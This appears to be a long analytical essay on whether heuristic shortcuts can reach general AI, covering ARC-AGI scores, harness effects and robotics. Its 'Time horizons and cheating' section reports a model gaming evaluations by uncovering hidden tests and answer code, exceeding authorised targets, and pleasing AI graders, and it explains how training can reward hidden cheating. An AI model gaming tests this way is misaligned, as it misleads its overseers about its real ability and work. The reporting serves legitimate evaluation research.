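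Joint training doesn't prevent all interference, since other mechanisms in a language model can override its circuit for sound syllogistic reasoning. Still, engineers no longer have to find and fix each conflict, because further training can reduce those that cause errors on the training data. Thórisson wanted systems that organise their own structure, and training does part of this. His argument therefore supports the mildest version of the claim, which covers only hand-written rules, much better than the versions that include learned shortcuts.

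### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to calling every improvement in a program progress towards general AI. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Journalists and companies have described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI.

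Past forecasts give the objection some support. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, raised similar hopes in the 1980s. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense they had never put into the rules. Mitchell also notes that several car makers had promised self-driving cars by 2020.

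These failures show that early success is weak evidence that a method will reach its goal, but they don't show that it must fall short. The comparison with the monkey is convincing because everyone knows how high trees grow and how far away the moon is. Nobody knows how far heuristic methods can go or how far they would need to go to reach general intelligence. Mitchell herself called it a matter of debate whether larger networks and more data would be enough for understanding.

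Both sides can cite chess. Dreyfus remarked in the 1960s that no computer could yet play a decent game, and he later lost to a program at MIT. Heuristic search kept improving until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so it went much further in chess than one would have expected from the early programs. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and its success brought nobody much closer to a machine that could hold a conversation.

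### Minds as collections of tricks

The opposite view is that tricks must be able to produce intelligence because the human mind consists of them. Minsky more or less held this view in *The Society of Mind*, which describes the mind as made of many agents that are mindless on their own. Michaud and colleagues note that these agents resemble their quanta.

Evolution offers one reason to believe it. The biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes do with whatever is lying around. Selection accumulates small changes that help and never redesigns an animal from scratch. A brain that evolved this way may well contain many special-purpose mechanisms with no single principle behind them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Mitchell quotes, thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience about how to survive, and that deliberate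 reasoning is only a thin layer on top.

This history doesn't settle how minds work now. Tinkering can also produce a general mechanism, such as an ability to learn, and selection would keep it if it was useful. Even if Moravec is right, a stock of tricks that took a billion years to build is a discouraging model for programmers, though less so for methods that learn quickly.

A second reason is that simple rules can work remarkably well. Gigerenzer's favourite example is the gaze heuristic, by which a fielder keeps the angle of his gaze steady as he runs to catch a ball that is already high in the air. Suppose he looks up at 45 degrees when the ball is 20 metres above his eyes. He is then 20 metres from the point directly below it. If he keeps the angle at 45 degrees, he must be 5 metres from that point when the ball is 5 metres up. In general, the distance is

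distance = height / tan(angle),

and with a constant angle it shrinks to zero as the ball comes down to eye level.

To calculate the landing point instead, he would need the ball's speed and direction, its spin, the air resistance and the wind. He needs none of these to use the heuristic, because they all affect the ball's path, which he is already watching. The heuristic also corrects errors as he runs. If a gust of wind changes the angle, he speeds up or slows down.

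The gaze heuristic is close to a general algorithm for being in the right place when the ball comes down, provided that the fielder can run fast enough. It doesn't predict where the ball will land, so he couldn't use it to warn a spectator. A robot that used it would be doing the same thing as a good fielder, so it would be odd to call that a poor imitation of catching.

The example of catching a ball proves that some intelligent behaviour rests on simple rules, but not that all of it does. The player gets constant feedback, and a single visible angle provides nearly all the information needed. Planning a journey or understanding an argument may not have any such cue.

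### Choosing among the tricks

A collection of tricks also needs a way to select the right one. The gaze heuristic doesn't help a fielder with a ball rolling along the ground, and he has to recognise this before he looks up. If people are good at choosing between simple rules, that ability may account for much of their intelligence.

There are several ways to choose among shortcuts or combine them. Brooks gave some layers of his robots fixed priority over others. In the arithmetic circuits of language models, every rule that matches a problem adds to the score of some answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. A robot can also learn the choice, as did a table-tennis robot that Fabisch and colleagues describe. Its builders taught it 25 strokes by moving its arm by hand. When a ball approached, the robot predicted its path, and a gating network combined the strokes into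 a weighted average that suited that path. At first the robot returned 74.4% of the balls that a person served to it, and after an hour of play it returned 88%. It received no new demonstrations in that hour, so it improved by making better use of the strokes it already had.

The choice was fairly easy in table tennis, because a few numbers describe the ball's path and similar paths call for similar strokes. In the car wash question, the hard part is recognising that the usual rule about short distances doesn't apply. A selector that relies on familiar wording to decide this is another heuristic hack, and an examiner can defeat it the same way as the rules it selects from. Adding a second selector to supervise the first helps only if the second can detect mistakes that the first can't.

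A selector must also detect when none of its tricks fits. The table-tennis robot always used some mixture of its 25 strokes, and its model for predicting the ball's path ignored spin. A heavily spun serve could therefore make it choose a stroke suited to the wrong path.

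## How far general learning methods have gone past hand-built heuristics

The table-tennis robot's builders demonstrated every stroke, and the robot learned only how to combine them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks such hand-built parts rarely last. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and pleases them. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder further progress. Finally, a method that relies on more computation overtakes the program.

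Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling cost of computation. During a single project, computing power hardly changes, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the cost of a computation halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much after twenty years. A chess program that relies on search can use the extra power without anyone rewriting it. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, examining 1,000 times as many positions lets the program look ahead almost one more move by each player, even if it considers every legal move.

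Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 through massive search. Go programmers spent another twenty years using human knowledge to avoid search, until programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves did far better. In speech recognition, starting in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced methods in which programmers specified the features to look for, such as edges.

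These cases support the claim that hand-written rules reach a plateau, but they are not a controlled test. Sutton chose fields in which computation had outperformed such rules, and a method can fall behind a rival while it is still improving. As with Winograd schemas, researchers largely stopped working on the rules once a better method appeared. Deep Blue is also a mixed case, because its programmers wrote many rules for judging positions, with help from grandmasters.

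Sutton's argument also gives reason to doubt that adding more shortcuts eventually stops improving a system. He considers the contents of minds endlessly complex, so he wants researchers to build in only methods that let the machine find good approximations itself. Those approximations may well be heuristic hacks, and if learning can keep adding them as computation grows, there is no obvious limit to what the collection can do. But a learned system might also outperform hand-built ones because it has found general algorithms, and Sutton's history doesn't show which explanation is right.

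### Where the human work went

Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still building in knowledge, but elsewhere. He pointed out that the designers of convolutional networks built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from examples would take far more computation.

Brooks also describes a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that American stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network could not use this difference because the colour a camera records depends on much more than the object's colour, and it had not learned the relationship from tens of millions of training pictures. Someone could collect and label pictures until the network learned it, but Brooks regards that as building in knowledge just as much as writing a routine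 for colour. He wants researchers to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity and electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks underestimated how far one design could go when he wrote that most problems still needed a network designed for them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), developers kept improving language models from 2019 to 2024 by adding data and computation to the transformer, a design from 2017. Brooks was right about the data, since π0.5 learned from demonstrations that somebody had to record in about a hundred homes, but demonstrating how to fold a shirt is different work from writing rules for folding one.

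### Puzzles meant to defeat memory

Chollet, who argues that language models are collections of small programs, has designed a series of tests where remembered patterns should help little. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another. A system has to work out the rule from a few example pairs and apply it to a new grid.

The history of this test partly follows Sutton's pattern. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs dominated for three years. By July 2026 a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The improvement came from new methods rather than more computation of the same kind. Scores rose when developers had models reason at length before answering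 or train further on the test puzzle's own examples. Text prediction alone did level off on this test, as Chollet had expected. The foundation reports that models trained only to predict text still did poorly in March 2026.

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that shortcuts also contributed. A developer can have a model generate and solve puzzles of the same type, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, a new one rarely differs much from those used in training. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning used the test's colour codes (3 for green, 6 for magenta) even though the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not that it had been trained on the private puzzles.

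### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't matter. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. An easy first level introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine it with others. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with half the code of two separate solutions. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately differ from the 25 public ones.

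For each level it completes, a model scores

(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a limit slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as a good human tester gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Official runs stop after five times the human number of actions, so a model that only just finished every level would score about 4%. At the release, every model scored below 1%, which means that they failed to finish most levels and had not simply wasted moves.

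The best of those scores was 0.37% when first published, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50% in the foundation's revised April figures. The next two scores in the table come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All are for ARC Prize's standard set-up.

| Model | Score on semi-private games |
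|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The foundation's claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

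GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note listed, in order, how far to extend or retract the coloured parts of a mechanism. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added others to fight guards, predict patrols and compare its predictions with the screen. This looks more like working out a procedure for a new case than retrieving an old one. The notes are better evidence of how a model reasons than Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59, because in the standard set-up a model depends on its notes to carry its conclusions from one move to the next.

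### The model or the software around it

A language model keeps nothing between requests unless software sends it back. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

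OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a technique known as compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, using a second harness with the same two features. The results for different amounts of reasoning were as follows.

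| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses the top row, where Astra with its reasoning turned off beat the best standard score by 34 percentage points. The harness clearly made a large difference, but it contained no strategies for the games, so it could only help a model that could find its own. GPT-5.6 Sol had very similar help from OpenAI's harness and scored 38.3%, on easier games. The 99.9% therefore reflects both Astra and the memory it was built to use, while the 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing companies, since every model gets the same harness. Astra's 99.9% and Sol's official 7.8%, which many reports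 compared, come from different tests. Outsiders can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so they can't check how the model used it.

A harness with built-in strategies differs from a general one because, like other hand-written tricks, it may help on one task and not on another. Researchers at Duke University designed such a harness around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Chollet makes the same distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. In the competition for the private games, ARC Prize found that one prize-winning program did best with all its extra components switched off.

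Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with it, while the official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a self-reported score means little without details of the games and the software.

### Training on similar games

Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising solutions but not from practising on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this objection to Opus 5's 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on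 another that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right. Practice on similar games can teach a model to explore and test its guesses, skills that are useful in any unfamiliar game. A game that combines rules in an unusual way shows how well those skills transfer. The Witness result suggests that they did not transfer very well for Opus 5, but it does not apply to Astra.

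The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months shows that general-purpose models had not reached a plateau in early 2026, but it doesn't refute the claim that a collection of shortcuts levels off. Developers changed their training methods between models, so the rise isn't evidence of what more effort of the same kind would have achieved. No one has shown that Astra chooses its moves using many narrow rules, either. If Astra uses general algorithms, the claim could still be true of collections of shortcuts, but it wouldn't limit models that learn general algorithms. A score of 99.9% also leaves the test no room to measure improvement, and its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

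### Time horizons and cheating

The research organisation METR uses a measure without a fixed maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model tasks that people have also done and fits a curve to its success rate,

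success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time people need, h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, for example, β is 1 and the horizon is four hours.

The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks. Suppose that in half of the sixteen-hour attempts scored as failures, the model had passed by breaking the rules. If METR counted those attempts as successes, the success rate on these tasks would rise from 20% to 60%, and the horizon would rise from four hours to about 50, far longer than any task in the test.

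In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

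| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

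### How training can reward cheating

Reading the answer is a heuristic hack because it passes the test without solving the problem, and it fails when there is no answer to read. Reinforcement learning can make this behaviour more common. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. If the checker checks only the result, a success achieved by cheating gets the same score as an honest one.

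Suppose honest attempts at a hard programming task succeed 10% of the time, and attempts that cheat by first uncovering the hidden tests succeed 90% of the time. At the start, the model cheats in 1% of its attempts. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to its success, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows ninefold each round. Cheating then accounts for 8% of attempts after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. Real training changes the model more gradually, but in the same direction.

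Training discourages cheating if a checker detects it and scores it as failure. But if the checker catches only clumsy attempts, training favours the ones it misses. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so training may not fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

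OpenAI later tested whether models would exceed their instructions when given difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The problem may not have gone away, though the evidence for this is one observer's opinion rather than a measurement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on a newer version from November, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

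### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Critics therefore object that benchmark scores, which usually also depend on automatic marking, exaggerate how well models do in general. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements, adding longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

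The results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These findings cover only one moment, so they show a gap but cannot show that progress has stalled.

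OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a short series of results from the company's own research work, estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that AI agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He is right that benchmarks overstate current ability, since the agents still failed more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's tests put the time horizon at about a week. He also finds that the length of real tasks agents complete reliably is growing much more slowly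 than benchmark-based forecasts predict. Even so, success on both groups of OpenAI's tasks at least doubled in seven months.

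## What the evidence implies for research on general AI

Companies have responded to gains like OpenAI's by scaling their learning methods further. Other researchers favour models that predict the consequences of actions, neural networks combined with explicit knowledge, or, in robotics, conventionally engineered systems that collect data for later learning. These programmes differ partly because their supporters accept different versions of the claim that shortcuts fall short of intelligent behaviour.

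### Scaling with more varied data

Developers who rely on scaling need to accept only that the performance of hand-written rules levels off. They can still expect learned systems to keep improving, either because training keeps adding useful shortcuts or because it finds general algorithms, as it did in a small network trained on modular addition. They build larger models, collect more varied data, and use reinforcement learning where a program can check the result.

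In robotics, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the aim as teaching a model enough varied behaviours that it can learn new skills from little further data. Nobody would then have to demonstrate everything a robot might do. If this works, broader training should reduce the data each new task needs, and results on unfamiliar tasks should keep improving. The best result on unfamiliar tasks so far is GPT-6 Astra's score on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

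In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) objects that people still do the hardest part of the work. A well-structured problem, such as winning at chess, has a known starting point, a set of permitted moves and a test for success. Protecting Venice from the sea lacks this structure because someone must first decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or reduce carbon emissions. In Roitblat's view, the designers of language models turn every task into a well-structured problem, so the machine only has to adjust its weights.

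Roitblat illustrates what is missing with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement, but it would have to start again for a larger board. A person may instead notice that each domino covers one black and one red square. If the missing corners are both red, 32 black squares and 30 red ones remain, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat thinks that current models can repeat this solution because it is on the web, but that they could not find a similar insight for a problem nobody had solved.

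He was writing about models from 2025 or earlier, and Astra's results weaken his objection, because the model had to work out the structure of each game itself. But the designers gave each game fixed actions and a goal, so the test doesn't show whether a model could decide what the problem in Venice is.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

Fortune (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, believed scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. His view is close to the strongest version of the claim, applied to systems that learn mainly from text.

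LeCun wants to build world models, networks that predict what will happen after a given action. Before moving, a robot would try out many sequences of actions in its world model and compare each predicted result with its goal. It would carry out the first step of the best sequence, look at the scene again and repeat the process. The network predicts an abstract summary of the scene rather than every pixel, so it doesn't have to compute details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

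A car with a good world model would brake for a pedestrian because it predicted a collision, whether or not the brake light was on. The programme therefore predicts that such systems will cope better with new situations and need fewer demonstrations.

In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories where nobody had collected training data for it. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. However, these were short tasks, and the system was sensitive to camera position. The two programmes are not strict alternatives, since Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (2026) uses a related idea, and part of its training included images of how the scene should look a little later.

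The main objection is that a network can learn shortcuts for prediction too. The models trained on taxi journeys predicted legal turns almost perfectly, but the map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets. Recordings of careful drivers contain few collisions, so a world model trained on them might predict collisions badly. Planning can make such mistakes worse. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup can pass through the edge of a table, a search for the shortest movement will tend to choose that path.

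### Adding explicit knowledge

A much older programme started with John McCarthy. According to Levesque's *On Our Best Behaviour*, he proposed that a system should store much of what it knows as explicit statements and work out what follows from them. Such a system could answer the crocodile question by combining a statement about legs with one about hedges.

Levesque named two obstacles. The first is that people learn much of what they know through language, yet seem to need extensive knowledge to understand language. A program that can't read therefore can't acquire the knowledge it needs to read. Levesque suggested starting with a small stock of knowledge, using it to understand simple texts, and building up from there. The second is computation. Even a child's knowledge involves causes, uncertainty and other people's beliefs, and logical reasoning about all of these seems to take far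 too much computing. He wanted researchers to explore methods that fall between looking up a fact and full logical reasoning.

Language models have partly overcome the first obstacle, because they learn a great deal from text without starting from a hand-built store of knowledge. They have not reduced the amount of computation that full logical reasoning requires.

In 2020, Marcus proposed combining neural networks with explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the people and objects under discussion. In one of his examples, a text said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, but GPT-2, an early language model, placed the clothes "at my mom's house". The answer was a location, as the question required, but GPT-2 had not kept track of the clothes.

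Marcus also described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers from even examples only, all of which end in 0. It copied other even numbers correctly but turned 0011 into 0010 and 1111 into 1110. During training, the correct output for the last digit was always 0, so the unit for that digit learned to produce 0 whatever the input. A person sees the rule "copy every digit" and applies it to the last one as well. An engineer could build in that rule, but a network that used the same weights for every digit could also learn it. The failure therefore doesn't show that explicit rules are the only remedy.

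Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Language models have since improved so much that this looks wrong as a forecast about scaling. Marcus could reply that newer models have acquired internal models of the kind he meant, much as Othello-GPT acquired a model of its board. But if training can produce such models, engineers have less reason to build them in.

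### Guarantees for chains of reasoning

In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) makes a newer proposal for joining learning to logic. He argues that nothing in language models' training gives good grounds for trusting the content of what they write, but he doesn't claim that the models have reached a plateau.

Most people can tell that Aristotle didn't own a coffee machine, and so can recent language models, though neither needed examples of what Greek philosophers owned. They presumably combine separate pieces of knowledge, such as when Aristotle lived and when coffee machines appeared. Valiant calls this chaining, and his system, Robust Logic, is meant to make it reliable.

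Suppose a text says that Bob insulted Joe and that Sue likes Joe. A system might have learned that people tend to take revenge on anyone who insults someone they like:

Insulted(x, y) and Likes(z, y) → Revenges(z, x).

To make such rules easier to learn, Valiant would have a separate program analyse the text and attach extra tokens to the names. Bob gets a token for insulting, Joe gets one for being insulted and one for being liked, and Sue gets one for liking. A network can then learn the rule as a combination of four tokens. Valiant proves that rules of this type correspond to formulas that a program can learn efficiently if the formulas are simple enough. He also proves that these formulas predict correctly when no relation occurs twice in the same scene.

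He also gives a guarantee for chaining rules. If two rules are each right 90% of the time, a conclusion that depends on both should be right at least 80% of the time, because the two error rates add up to at most 20%. With ten rules, the guaranteed accuracy is zero if each rule is right 90% of the time and 90% if each is right 99% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the rules stay equally accurate on the cases where the system uses them, so it offers little protection against a distribution shift.

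Repeated relations are another difficulty. If Sue likes Joe and Joan likes Bill, both women have the token for a person who likes someone, so the formula wrongly predicts that Joan will take revenge on Bob. BERT made a similar mistake on HANS when it ignored who had paid whom. Valiant expects a trained network to learn something better than the bare formula. As an extreme measure, a system could avoid making predictions about relations in passages that repeat them.

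The proposal also depends on the program that analyses the text. The 2019 reasoning program for Winograd schemas did much worse when a parser replaced the people who had prepared its sentences. The amount of computation may also be a problem. If each token became ten, the part of a standard transformer that compares every token with every other would do 100 times as much work. Valiant hopes that networks requiring less computation would be sufficient if the text were more explicit. He has not tested the new encoding and says that it needs experiments. The best evidence he cites is a small 2008 study in which chaining with an earlier version of Robust Logic improved the prediction of missing words.

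### Searching for programs

Chollet accepts the strongest version of the claim, so he wants a system to write a new program for each unfamiliar task instead of selecting one it has already learned. In this approach, called program synthesis, the system searches for a short program that reproduces the given examples, then runs it on the new case.

Searching for the right program is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible five-step programs. Chollet would use a trained network to suggest the most promising operations. If it narrowed the choice to five at each step, only 3,125 programs would remain. The system would also save useful pieces of its programs for later tasks, so it should learn new tasks from very few examples.

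However, the network that guides the search may rely on shortcuts. If it gives the right operation a low probability, the system will never try that operation. On ARC-AGI-1, general-purpose models have also far outscored the early programs that searched through hand-written operations. GPT-6 Astra's programs for mazes and guards are a more encouraging example of program synthesis. But Astra wrote them without the kind of search system Chollet describes, so scaling may achieve part of what he wants.

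### Letting engineered robots collect the data

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg agrees with Sutton that general learning methods will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he thinks conventional engineering is still the best way to start. He argues that the problem is a shortage of data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest reported robot dataset contained about one year of recordings.

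Other sources of data have limits. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that engineers can't model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't reliably recover the exact movements of hands and fingers from it.

Goldberg therefore wants companies to use robots for limited tasks, with software that combines learned networks and conventional modules. One conventional module calculates the joint angles that bring a gripper to a given point, and engineers can test or replace it without changing the rest. The robots record data as they work, and this data helps them improve and learn related tasks. Goldberg predicts that this cycle can eventually provide enough data for general-purpose robots.

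His best example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help. The company used the data to develop machines that stack packages, which is a very different task from sorting them.

At Ambi's average rate of 5.5 years of data per year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. If that rate doubled every year, it would take just over 14 years. Goldberg's programme therefore depends on rapid growth in data collection. It also depends on variety, since π0.5 improved when its training included more homes. Ambi's packages differ, but the task and the warehouse hardly change. The 100,000-year target is also uncertain, because a robot model that starts with a network trained on web data may need far less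 robot data than a language model needs text.

Roboticists still disagree about how far data alone can go. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarises a debate on the question at a major robotics conference in May 2025. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports the view that robots will probably need both data and models, though nobody has settled which they should rely on more.

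### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch

Goldberg's argument is mainly about the amount of data. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that many companies were collecting the wrong kind. They hoped to teach humanoid robots manual skills using videos of people, or data from people operating the robots remotely with little or no sense of touch.

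Brooks points out that the great successes of machine learning relied on engineers to prepare the input. Speech recognition programs, for example, often cut the sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies. This method builds on work for telephone networks, whose engineers had to find out what listeners need in order to understand a voice. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.

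The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks thinks that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, while current robot policies map sensor readings directly to actions. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

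The match experiment shows that touch is very useful, but the woman did eventually light the match. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand, so the experiment can't show how well vision alone would have worked.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, set a better test. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he challenged researchers to have robots do 15 household tasks and predicted that truly useful general-purpose robots would require new techniques. Brooks cited the tasks as examples of what humanoids would have to do. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company did not mention Brooks, but its results bear directly on his argument because its robots had simple grippers and no force sensors.

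The robots used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52%, with 72% of the steps completed, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. A comparison model that had the same kind of task-specific training but lacked the earlier robot training never succeeded, and completed 9% of the steps on average. This supports the scaling programme's prediction that broad experience makes new skills easier to learn.

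Holson told Scientific American that cameras near the fingers let a robot see forces indirectly. When it spreads peanut butter, for instance, it can see the knife bend and the bread give way. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* includes his admission that he was wrong to expect this task to need force feedback and using keys to need hands with many fingers.

Brooks's claim that visual data can't possibly be enough therefore looks too strong for tasks like these. But the robots failed about half the time, and Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or another sock might make them fail. He said each step towards generality seemed to need about ten times as much data. Some tasks were also beyond the hardware. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool the rules didn't allow. These results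 don't test Brooks's forecast about profitable humanoids, which someone could refute by deploying one before late 2035.

### What researchers expect

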